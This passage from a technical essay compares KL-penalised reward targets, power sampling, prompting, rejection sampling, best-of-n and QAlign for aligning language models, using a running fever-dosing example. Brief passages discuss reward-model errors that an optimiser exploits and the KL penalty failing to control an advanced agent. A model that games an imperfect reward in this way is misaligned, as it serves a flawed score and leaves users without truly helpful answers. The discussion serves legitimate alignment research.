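The target also inherits the base model's coverage, the probability it gives to the desired outputs. Reweighting multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an output with zero probability stays at zero. If β = 1 and all other outputs have a reward of zero, an output with a base probability of one in a billion would need a reward of about 21 to become as likely as all the others together. Ideal RLHF has the same limitation because it has the same optimum.

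Real training often has a target other than Q\*. The RLHF Book shows a run in which developers trained the open model OLMo-2-7B directly from its base version, using rewards that a program could verify and β set to zero. The reward climbed over about a million episodes while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, which the lecture describes as healthy. With β at zero, any distribution confined to top-scoring outputs is optimal, so Q\* doesn't describe the run's target.

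*Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that even in ordinary RLHF, explicitly penalising divergence from the initial model often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has diverged by a set amount. The penalty gives a higher reward-model score for the same divergence, but no more true reward. A sampler that matches ideal penalised training therefore does not necessarily match the models developers release.

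### Is closeness to web text worth having?

The target distribution stays near the base model, which imitates web text. When Korbak presented the argument online, readers disagreed about whether this closeness is valuable in itself. Korbak's replies quote one objection that staying near the original distribution "feels like more of a hack" than working out what one cares about and optimising that.

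This objection is strong where a best answer exists. A spread of slightly longer paths doesn't help somebody who wants the shortest path through a maze, nor does an occasional unhelpful reply help the parent. If variety is useful, the reward can include it. Someone who draws ten attempts at a problem could reward each attempt for succeeding where the earlier ones had failed, and there is little reason to think that web text has the right amount of variety for that purpose. On this view, the penalty is useful mainly during training, because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing too quickly for the reward model to remain accurate.

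Korbak and colleagues claim that nobody would want a model that produced only one output, even if that output were truly the best. They partly retract this in a footnote on translation and summarisation, where they concede that a user may want only the single best output. They reply that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most probable output is often poor, while procedures that compare many samples find better ones. Neither point quite answers the objection. The most probable output is not the one with the highest reward, and a procedure that draws forty samples to find one good answer still returns only that answer.

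The better argument for staying close to the base model is that the reward is imperfect. Korbak suggests that web text may already be roughly aligned with what people want, so the reward only has to adjust it. The reward model then needs to be accurate only on text resembling web text, which is much easier than being accurate on every possible string. He adds that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly.

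For example, suppose the fever example has a fifth answer, a piece of impressive nonsense to which the base model gives a probability of 0.0001. It should get a reward of −1, but the reward model scores it at 4. The target distribution gives this answer a probability of 0.4% at β = 1, 6% at β = 0.5, and nearly 100% at β = 0.1. Someone who always picked the highest-scoring answer would pick the nonsense whenever it was among the candidates.

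Some people also want to stay close to the base model because they value it as a predictor. If its distribution holds knowledge about the world, an output drawn from a conditional of that distribution is still a kind of prediction of what the text would probably say given that it met some condition. Outputs from a heavily optimised model are no longer predictions in this sense. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a related point in favour of the penalty, which is that for most of the conditions people want RLHF to impose, they don't want the reward maximised without bound.

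Much of the dispute is about how accurate feedback can become. Someone who expects accurate feedback even on whether a model is telling the truth has much less reason to stay near web text than someone who thinks such feedback will never exist. The OLMo run is consistent with this, since a program can check the answer to a sum. The case for staying near web text is much stronger for medical advice or honesty, where a fallible model assigns the score.

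Staying close to the base model is still a limited safeguard. The base model gave the harmful answer 30% of the time, and staying close to it preserves some of that tendency along with its fluency and knowledge. It also fails to protect against some reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows this for heavy-tailed errors, where huge overestimates are not rare enough. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* argues that a KL penalty cannot reliably control an advanced agent when the base model only predicts how some trusted agent would behave.

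### Models that act

The discussion so far assumes that the model writes one text and stops. A model that queries a search engine or holds a conversation also receives replies it did not write, and the outcome depends partly on them. Some of Korbak's readers objected that such a model is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and that the goal should be the best policy, not a faithful distribution over texts.

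Korbak largely accepted this. A policy is a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and each may collapse onto its best action, which he thought was arguably desirable. He attributed the remaining difference to whether one wants a decision-maker, for which language training is a means to an end, or something closer to an oracle that draws on human knowledge, for which closeness to human text may matter in itself.

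*Agentic Monte Carlo* states the equivalence for trajectories, meaning whole sequences of what an agent does and encounters. The last step of the proof sets the candidate distribution equal to the target. An agent can do that only if it controls everything the target reweights, but it controls its own actions and not the world's responses. Korbak notes in another comment that, as a result, reweighting whole trajectories by exponentiated reward makes an agent optimistic, as though the world would always respond in its favour.

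Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1, or a gamble that gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is the worse choice because its average reward is only 0.6. If the base model picks each action half the time, reweighting trajectories at β = 1 raises the gamble's probability to 64%, because it multiplies the weight of the rare wins by 20. It also makes the gamble succeed 83% of the time, although no sampler can change the gamble's odds. Under the penalised objective, the agent does best by reweighting its actions by their average rewards, which makes it gamble 40% of the time.

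## How far do the model's own probabilities and a prompt go?

The target distribution needs a reward, which somebody has to build and which may be wrong. A sampler that worked without one would avoid that work and that risk. It could use the base model's own probabilities, which a prompt can shift. The simplest method is to look for the most probable output, on the theory that a model trained on human writing should give good writing high probability.

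### Why the most probable text is often bad

Holtzman and colleagues tested this theory on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 762 million weights. They gave it the openings of web pages, generated passages of up to 200 tokens, and counted how many ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced such endings in 73.66% of passages. Beam search, which extends several partial outputs at once and keeps the most probable, produced them in 28.94%. The rate for human text was 0.28%. Plain sampling almost never looped, but its text drifted into nonsense.

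Each repetition of a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again. The model also gives the looping text a much higher probability than human text. The geometric mean of the token probabilities was 0.67 in the greedy output and 0.08 in human text.

Holtzman and colleagues blamed the sampler. They argued that people avoid stating the obvious, so their writing keeps moving to less predictable words, and a method that always favors predictable words will never sound human. On this view, a larger model trained in the same way would have the same problem.

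Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the log-likelihood objective instead. In their model's greedy continuations, 43% of short token sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The model also predicted repeats too often when it was given human text and only had to predict the next token. Its top prediction had appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next token. Welleck and colleagues added a training term that lowers the probability of tokens already in the context, and human judges preferred the resulting model with beam search to the ordinary model with nucleus sampling.

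The comparison of 62% with 49% is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect model's top prediction differs systematically from what people write. If a common word is 40% likely at some position and a thousand rarer words make up the rest, the common word is always the top prediction, though people use it only 40% of the time. The improvement from the new training term is better evidence, but it shows only that a different objective can make beam search usable.

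Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that a model's most probable output, the mode, can be bad even when the model has learned its data distribution perfectly. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten junk texts instead. Each good abstract is so improbable that a junk text becomes the mode once junk makes up more than about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the examples. With so little junk in the data, plain sampling would practically never produce it.

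They also searched exhaustively for the modes, or most probable responses, of real models. The base model LLaMA-7B had an empty mode for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For two post-trained versions, Alpaca and Guanaco, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The base model's non-empty modes came mostly from factual questions with a single answer. This fits the explanation, because the probability of a good answer to such questions isn't split among many responses.

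A model's most probable output can be atypical. The survey by Welleck and colleagues illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, although its probability is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. Beam search can also produce atypical translations. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) drew 1,000 plain samples per sentence from translation models trained on little data. On text from an unfamiliar domain, the beam-search output appeared among those samples for fewer than one sentence in ten.

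Plain sampling is vulnerable to a different kind of noise. If every word in a corpus of 100-word stories has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error, a faithful model produces a clean story only about once in 38,000 samples, while its mode has no errors. Truncation and low temperature help here. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) give a related reason to truncate. A model's errors can give some probability to tokens that could never occur, and they prove that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold leaves only tokens with nonzero true probability.

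Repetition is still a practical problem, especially for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran several open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. A student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so some of the student's looping must come from errors in what it learned.

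One of their explanations connects the loops to log-likelihood training. Suppose the training text takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, it maximizes log-likelihood by giving each of them 14%. Restating the fact is then the most probable action, at 30%, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. A higher temperature breaks most of the loops, but the student's answers remain longer than the teacher's, and Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. Even so, according to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), the documentation for DeepSeek-R1 recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, and that for Qwen3 advises against greedy decoding.

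Both the sampler and the training can cause bad outputs. Searching for the most likely output fails even with a perfect model, and errors in learning make the failure worse.

### Sharpening has no information about values

A sampler can favour probable outputs without going all the way to the mode. Sharpening a distribution means raising every probability to a power α greater than one and rescaling the results to add up to one. In the fever example, with α = 4, it gives:

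| Answer | Reward | Base probability | Sharpened probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unhelpful | 0 | 0.50 | 0.879 |
| B, harmful | −1 | 0.30 | 0.114 |
| C, good | 1 | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| D, excellent | 2 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The harmful answer becomes less common, but only because it was not already the most common answer. The two good answers together fall from 20% to under 1%, and the average reward falls from −0.05 to −0.11. If B had been the most common answer, sharpening would have made the parent more likely to receive the dangerous dose.

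*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that sharpening is reward-based sampling with the model's own log-probability as the reward. If the reward r is β(α − 1) log Q(y), the target Q(y) × exp(r/β) becomes Q(y) to the power α, after rescaling. Whether this helps depends on whether the common answers to a given question are also the good ones.

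For some questions, such as sums, the correct answer can be the most common one even if most people are wrong, because their wrong answers differ while the right answers agree. Sharpening then raises the correct answer's share. It doesn't help when a calibrated model has to guess an obscure birthday, because 365 equal probabilities are still equal after each is raised to the fourth power.

### Power sampling

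In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sharpened the distribution over whole outputs and got results close to those of reinforcement learning on reasoning tests. Their target, the power distribution, is the base model's distribution over complete texts raised to the power α. It differs from low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token probability to the same power.

Suppose the first token of an output is a with probability 0.6 or b with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely continuations follow a, so each complete text beginning with a has probability 0.06. Only one continuation follows b, so that text has probability 0.4. At α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights the first tokens by 0.6² and 0.4², which gives a 69% chance of a. The power distribution instead squares the probability of each complete text. These squares sum to 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 for a and 0.4² = 0.16 for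 b, which gives an 82% chance of b.

The difference matters in reasoning because some early choices are probable but don't lead to any one highly probable continuation. A vague opening to a proof may have many moderately probable continuations, while a precise opening may have a single highly probable one. Low temperature favours the vague opening, and the power distribution favours the precise one.

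Sampling from the power distribution exactly would mean adding up the powers of every possible text. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates. Their sampler works on blocks of 192 tokens:

1. It extends the text by one block, using the base model at a temperature of 1/α.
2. It picks a random position anywhere in the text so far and regenerates everything from there to the end of the block.
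3. It compares the new version with the old one and accepts the new one with probability

min(1, [Q(new) / Q(old)]^α × q(old | new) / q(new | old))

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times (ten in the main accounting), fixes the result as the starting point for the next block, and returns to step 1.

Here q(new | old) is the probability that step 2 turns the old version into the new one. The correction stops the sampler from favouring texts just because the regeneration step proposes them often. In the two-token example, with proposals drawn by plain sampling, the sampler always accepts a move from a text beginning with *a* to the one beginning with *b*, and accepts the reverse move 15% of the time. Over many moves, it ends up at *b* 82% of the time, as it should.

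Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they trained on mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. These are their results for the base model Qwen2.5-7B, with α = 4 for the reasoning tests:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 7.05 |
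| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% | 5.29 |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% | 7.62 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, without training or checking answers. But on the mathematics test, low temperature alone accounted for 13 of the 21 points gained. The programming comparison also favours power sampling, because GRPO had trained the models only on mathematics. On a third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GRPO cut the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so part of power sampling's 60-point lead there comes from that drop. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct had also been through post-training, so its results are weak evidence about base models.

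The helpfulness column is the closest to a test of alignment. It shows how often GPT-4-turbo preferred the model's response to its own on 805 everyday prompts, adjusted for response length. Power sampling raised this rate by a point and a half, but it remained low. Karan and Du didn't test honesty or harmlessness.

The method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on the mathematics test, and several groups have tried to make it faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) approximates the same target during ordinary generation and reports less than a tenth of the delay of the Metropolis–Hastings method. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates many candidate texts in parallel, weights each by how well it matches the power distribution, and reports a delay close to that of standard decoding.

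Talwar and colleagues doubt that any of these methods reaches its target. They found that, with a realistic amount of computation, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler accepts nearly any change that raises the probability and rejects most others, so it moves towards probable text and stops exploring. The parallel method did no better in their tests. Of 64 candidates, only about eight still carried meaningful weight after 64 tokens, and the finished texts had just six different beginnings among them.

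They then tried a crude substitute that runs 16 low-temperature outputs side by side. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four to which the base model assigns the highest probability and copies them. On the mathematics test, with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC*, 63.1% for low temperature and 39.0% for plain sampling. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from picking probable texts, however the sampler picks them.

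To test whether the power distribution is a good target, Talwar and colleagues trained models towards it directly. The post-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% on mathematics and 41.0% on graduate-level science, compared with 76.9% and 35.8% with *Power-SMC*. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct did worse on mathematics than with *Power-SMC*. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into uselessly short outputs, because a short text has fewer factors in its probability and so tends to be more probable. This is much the same failure as the empty mode of LLaMA-7B, and the samplers had avoided it because they never reached their target distribution.

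*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports better results from training towards the power distribution. In its tests, drawing 16 candidates added 12.4 points for the untrained model, and a model trained to imitate the power distribution gained 11.6 of those points with a single output. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on the starting model, as Talwar and colleagues found. Neither changes what sharpening can contribute to alignment, because a faster or more faithful sampler would still send the parent the unhelpful answer 88% of the time.

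### Trading probability for reward

For a model that has already moved towards high reward, there is a more exact reason to distrust probability as a guide to quality. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from the formula for the target distribution. Taking logarithms gives

log Q\*(y) = log Q(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

In a large batch of texts drawn from Q\*, the average of log Q\* is nearly always close to the negative of the distribution's entropy. Since log Z is fixed, the average of log Q plus the average of r/β is nearly constant. Across batches, the average log-probability under the base model therefore falls linearly as the average reward rises.

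At β = 1, the constant in the fever example is −0.95. The target has an average reward of 0.75 and an average base log-probability of −1.70. A large batch that happened to have an average reward of 0.80 would have an average base log-probability of about −1.75.

The result concerns averages over batches, so it doesn't imply that every improbable text is good. Quality here means only the reward model's score. Tan and colleagues extend the result to any aligned model by defining a "secret" reward from the ratio of that model's probabilities to the base model's. The trade-off follows almost automatically from this definition and doesn't show whether people would like the text.

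It can help developers choose sampling settings. Tan and colleagues found that ordinary methods such as nucleus sampling can move a post-trained model's outputs along the line, towards text with a higher probability under the base model or towards text with a higher reward. A developer who lowers the temperature of such a model to make it more reliable may lose some of what post-training added.

### A prompt as evidence

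Sharpening concentrates the model's distribution for a given prompt. Changing the prompt can make previously rare answers more likely. A base model continues whatever document the prompt begins, so any information in the prompt about that document changes the probabilities of the rest.

Suppose that 90% of the documents in which the fever question appears are forum threads and 10% are clinic leaflets, which give better answers. The operator adds a heading that is 50 times as common in leaflets as in forum threads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the document is a leaflet rises from 10% to about 85%, and the answers shift accordingly:

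| Answer | In forum threads | In leaflets | Without the heading | With the heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unhelpful | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| B, harmful | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| C, good | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| D, excellent | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The average reward rises to 0.98, higher than the reward-based target reached at β = 1, without anyone building a reward model. The information about values came from the operator, who chose the heading because they knew leaflets give better advice. Control tokens in pretraining work similarly, except that a prompt relies on distinctions already in ordinary text.

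In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They began each prompt with 14 invented conversations between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and the base model continued in the same manner. The conversations also show the model how to format an answer and where to end it, which a heading can't do.

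*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) developed the idea into a method called URIAL, which puts a fixed set of instructions and as few as three examples before every request. To support the method, the researchers compared base models with their post-trained versions. They took an answer written by the post-trained model and checked, at each position, which token the base model ranked first given the same preceding text. The base model's top token matched the answer at most positions, and the differences were mainly stylistic, such as transitional phrases and safety disclaimers. The researchers concluded that post-training is largely superficial, and their prompt considerably narrowed the gap between base and post-trained models.

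Agreement at most positions is a weaker finding than it sounds, because the base model predicted each token from the post-trained model's answer up to that point, which already contained the earlier good choices. A few disagreements can also matter a lot. If a 200-token answer has ten positions where post-training changed the top token, and the base model gives the new token a probability of 0.1 at each, those ten positions alone reduce the probability of the whole answer by a factor of ten billion. A refusal to recommend a dangerous dose may depend on a single word near the beginning.

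Lake, Choi and Durrett went further in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024). Other researchers had reported that post-training makes a model's answers less varied. Lake and colleagues argue that much of the lost variety was irrelevant or unhelpful material, and that a single post-trained answer often contains points that the base model would spread over several. They then tried to recover the post-trained answers from base models, using example conversations and short summaries of what an answer should contain. The base models' answers were about as similar to the post-trained model's answers as those were to one another.

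This is good evidence that a base model can write such answers, but weaker evidence that it would find them by itself, because a summary of the desired answer already contains most of the content. An operator who could supply the right summary for every question would also have little need for the model's advice.

Prompting also has limits because the prompt acts only as evidence. The heading in the example still leaves the harmful answer with a probability of 6%, and the rest of the prompt, including the user's message, is evidence too. If the parent's message contains phrasing that is 50 times as common in forum threads as in leaflets, it exactly cancels the heading and returns every answer to its original probability. A user who wants bad answers can use such phrasing deliberately.

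An instruction to behave well may also have little effect, as with the ordinary post-trained model in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The same instruction worked better on the models trained on more text about how AI systems behave, which suggests that a prompt's effect depends on what the model learned to associate with it from the training text. Even a perfect prompt only selects among the kinds of document the model has learned to imitate, and with a very capable predictor, the choice of document has its own risks.

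### Does the base model already contain the answers?

Power sampling and prompting can succeed only where the base model has good coverage. Researchers usually measure coverage with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

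Reinforcement learning often improves a model less by this measure than by single-attempt scores. The best-known finding is from Yue and colleagues in 2025. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes it, standard training on checkable problems often improves pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, which it sometimes makes worse. The training had moved probability towards solutions the base model could already produce, and some of the base model's rarer solutions disappeared. Karan and Du saw a similar pattern. With more than one attempt, power sampling solved more problems than GRPO, and at large k it matched the base model.

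A plausible reason is that the algorithm has no correct answer to reinforce when every sample on a problem fails. The problems that most need a new method are the least likely to produce a correct sample.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the opposite view, citing experiments in which pass@k rose substantially after training. It argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small subtasks it can already sometimes solve, and that the model can then combine them into solutions it couldn't reach before. For example, a base model that gets each step right half the time solves a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate to 95% per step, it solves the problem 36% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that training on an ordered series of problems can take a model beyond the base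 model's limits.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model gives nearly every text some positive probability, so strictly speaking, training never creates a solution from nothing. But someone who can make only a hundred attempts almost certainly won't find a solution that appears once in a million. Pass@k is also less informative on multiple-choice tests, where a high score may reflect luck more than ability. With four options, random guessing gives at least one correct answer in 16 attempts 99% of the time.

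Nearly all of this evidence concerns mathematics, science and programming, and it doesn't transfer directly to alignment. A polite refusal or sound everyday advice takes far fewer difficult steps than a competition proof, and the prompting experiments suggest that base models can write such refusals and advice. Coverage is more doubtful for long tasks in which the model has to behave well at every step, because small chances of failure add up over many steps, as they do in a proof.

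In the fever example, ten plain samples from the base model include at least one good or excellent answer 89% of the time, so coverage is not the obstacle for a question as ordinary as the parent's. But if a sampler returned the one the model rates most probable, the parent would get the unhelpful answer, A, in all but about one in a thousand tries.

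## How does drawing whole outputs and selecting among them work?

With a correct reward model, the parent would get a good answer whenever those ten samples included one. Several methods have the base model write complete answers and use the reward to decide which to keep. Most need neither the model's weights nor its probabilities. For now, we assume the reward is correct and consider only how well each method samples.

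### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws exactly from the target distribution Q\*. It repeats two steps until it accepts an answer:

1. Draw a complete answer y from the base model.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max) / β), where r_max is the highest reward any answer can get. Otherwise discard it.

In the fever example with β = 1, the rule accepts each answer with the same probability that the imaginary judge approves it in the Bayesian reading of the target. This probability ranges from 5% for B to 100% for D.

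In each round, the sampler returns answer y with probability Q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) × exp(−r_max/β). The product of the first two factors is the numerator of Q\*(y), and the third factor is the same for every answer. The accepted answers therefore follow Q\* exactly, and the sampler doesn't need to compute Z.

The sampler discards most of the answers it draws. The judge approved about 19% of the base model's answers, so the sampler needs about 5.3 draws on average to get one it keeps. At β = 0.5 it needs 12.5, and at β = 0.1 it needs 20, because it then accepts almost nothing but D, which the base model writes one time in twenty.

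The average number of draws equals the largest ratio between an answer's target probability and its base probability, which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls the sequence-level coverage coefficient. For D at β = 1, this ratio is 0.266/0.05. It is very large when the target favours answers that the base model rarely writes. If the target gives half its probability to an answer with a base probability of one in a million, the sampler needs at least 500,000 draws on average. Long answers make this worse, because the ratios for their parts multiply. If the target doubles the probability of the right wording in each of 50 sentences, the ratio for the whole answer is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

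The rule also requires knowing the highest possible reward. A developer who knew only that no reward exceeds 5 would have to use 5 as the ceiling, which raises the average number of draws in the fever example from 5.3 to 107. Setting the ceiling too low reduces the number of draws, but the sampler is no longer exact, because it would have to accept answers with rewards above the ceiling more than 100% of the time.

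*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed ceiling with a learned one that depends on the output so far, allowing a controlled amount of error. On a toy problem in two dimensions, the sampler matched exact rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer calls to the model. The gain was smaller on a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text in steps instead of writing from left to right. The sampler used 20–40% fewer calls there than best-of-n, the method most people use in practice.

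### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws a fixed number of answers, n, and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no β or ceiling, and all the draws can run in parallel.

For n = 4 in the fever example, the sampler returns the harmful answer only if all four draws are harmful, which has probability 0.3⁴, or 0.008. It returns A or B if no draw is better than A, which has probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Subtracting the first number from the second gives 0.40 for A. The same calculation works for any answer and any n:

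| n | A, unhelpful | B, harmful | C, good | D, excellent | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.53 | 1.69 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.17 |

The last column is a formula that many papers used for the divergence of best-of-n from the base model. The derivation ranks all possible outputs by reward and gives each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to fall at any percentile, while the best of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) under that density. Since log u averages −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

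The derivation treats percentiles as continuous, which is accurate only if no single output has a noticeable probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general an upper bound. Drawing another copy of an answer doesn't change which answer is selected, so the true divergence grows more slowly when answers repeat. In the fever example it can never exceed log 20, or 3.0 nats, the divergence if best-of-n always returned D, whereas the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000.

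For long, open-ended answers, the gap is usually negligible because the model almost never writes the same text twice. The gap matters for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20. Papers that treated the formula as exact therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves from the base model and made the method's trade-off look worse than it is.

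They also bounded how often a best-of-n answer beats a plain sample. If we draw n + 1 answers, give n of them to the best-of-n sampler, and keep the other as the plain sample, then without ties the highest-scoring answer is among those n in n out of n + 1 cases. The best-of-n answer therefore wins at most 80% of the time at n = 4 and 99% at n = 99, so the returns diminish quickly. In the fever example, ties lower the rate at n = 4 to 76%, counting each tie as half a win.

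A closely related method, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, draws answers until one reaches a set reward. With a threshold of 1, the parent gets C 75% of the time and D 25%, after five draws on average. The average reward is 1.25 at a divergence of 1.61 nats, while the exponential target reaches about 1.54 at the same divergence. In their comparison, best-of-n also raised the reward more than rewind-and-repeat for the same divergence, but rewind-and-repeat raised it more for the same computation.

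### How close does best-of-n come to the target?

On the fever answers, best-of-4 has roughly the same average reward as the target at β = 1, but it distributes the probability differently. It gives the harmful answer 0.8%, while the target gives it 8%, and it gives the excellent answer 19%, while the target gives it 27%. They differ because best-of-n uses only the ranking of rewards. If D's reward were 2,000 instead of 2, best-of-n would behave identically, but the target would give D nearly all the probability.

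Best-of-n has an average reward only slightly below that of the exponential target, which is the optimum for a given divergence. At a divergence of 0.53 nats, the exponential target has an average reward of 0.85, and best-of-4 has 0.77. At the divergence of best-of-16, the figures are 1.58 and 1.53. Beirami and colleagues found the same pattern in another small example, where the two distributions were visibly different but had almost the same win rate at each divergence. For the parent, best-of-4 is arguably better than the optimum, because it nearly eliminates the dangerous dose.

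*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that the divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the target distribution, divided by output length, goes to zero as outputs get longer. The proof covers models in which each token depends on earlier ones, as it does in real text. But the comparison allows each distribution a fixed amount of divergence from the base model per token, so n has to grow exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, n is about seven for a 200-token answer and about 485 million for a 2,000-token one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) accordingly warns that best-of-n need not approximate the target at realistic values of n.

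Faria derives a rough conversion between n and β. If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-32 resembles the target at β = 0.52, and best-of-1,024 resembles the target at β = 0.32. The conversion matches the most common reward but not the spread, which narrows under best-of-n as n grows. It also shows that drawing more samples changes which target best-of-n approximates, so a developer can't approximate one particular target more closely by raising n.

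Soft best-of-n avoids this by separating the two settings. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). A tiny β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives plain sampling. With β fixed, the output distribution converges to the target as n grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the remaining KL divergence falls in proportion to 1/n. Its bound for the fever example at β = 1 is 0.28 nats for four draws and 0.013 for a hundred.

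Targets that strongly favor high-reward outputs still require many draws. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 nats with three draws at β = 1, but the same guarantee requires about 55,000 draws at β = 0.1. The bound may overstate the number of draws needed, but if the target puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the sampler still has to draw that answer at least once.

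### QAlign

Every method so far throws away whole answers, including the good parts. QAlign, which Faria developed with Noah Smith in 2025, revises one answer repeatedly instead. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, as power sampling does, but with a reward model in place of the model's own probabilities:

1. Draw a complete answer from the base model.
2. Pick a position in the current answer at random, with every token equally likely, and cut the answer there.
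3. Have the base model write a new ending from that point.
4. Accept the new version with probability

min(1, exp((r(new) − r(old)) / β) × length(old) / length(new))

5. If the sampler rejects the new version, keep the old one. Either way, return to step 2.

The sampler always accepts a change that raises the reward if the lengths are equal, and it sometimes accepts one that lowers the reward. At β = 1, it accepts a one-point drop 37% of the time. Accepting some drops keeps the sampler from becoming a search for the highest reward.

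The rule contains no base-model probabilities, although the target depends on them. In the general Metropolis–Hastings rule, they appear in the ratio of the two answers' target probabilities and again, inverted, in the ratio of the chances of proposing each answer from the other. They cancel because the base model itself writes the new endings. This leaves the difference in reward and a small correction for length, since any given position is less likely to be chosen as the cut in a longer text. QAlign therefore needs the base model only to continue a text from a given point. It could run on a closed model whose provider offers that through an interface, although the experiments used open models.

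With enough steps, the answers that QAlign passes through follow the target distribution for the given prompt and β. Unlike in best-of-n, more computation brings the answers closer to a fixed target. The number of steps needed depends on the problem. Suppose the four fever answers have equal lengths and no shared beginnings, so that every proposal is a fresh draw from the base model. The gap to the target then shrinks by about 19% per step, the same as the acceptance rate of rejection sampling. After 20 steps, no answer's probability is off by more than 1.6 percentage points. Any advantage QAlign has over independent draws must therefore come from keeping good beginnings.

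Faria and Smith first tested QAlign on school mathematics, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model they trained for the task on pairs of right and wrong solutions. QAlign improved accuracy over a single sample by a relative 35% on the standard test, GSM8K, and by a relative 98% on a harder variant with altered numbers and irrelevant clauses. Simple majority voting did as well on the harder variant.

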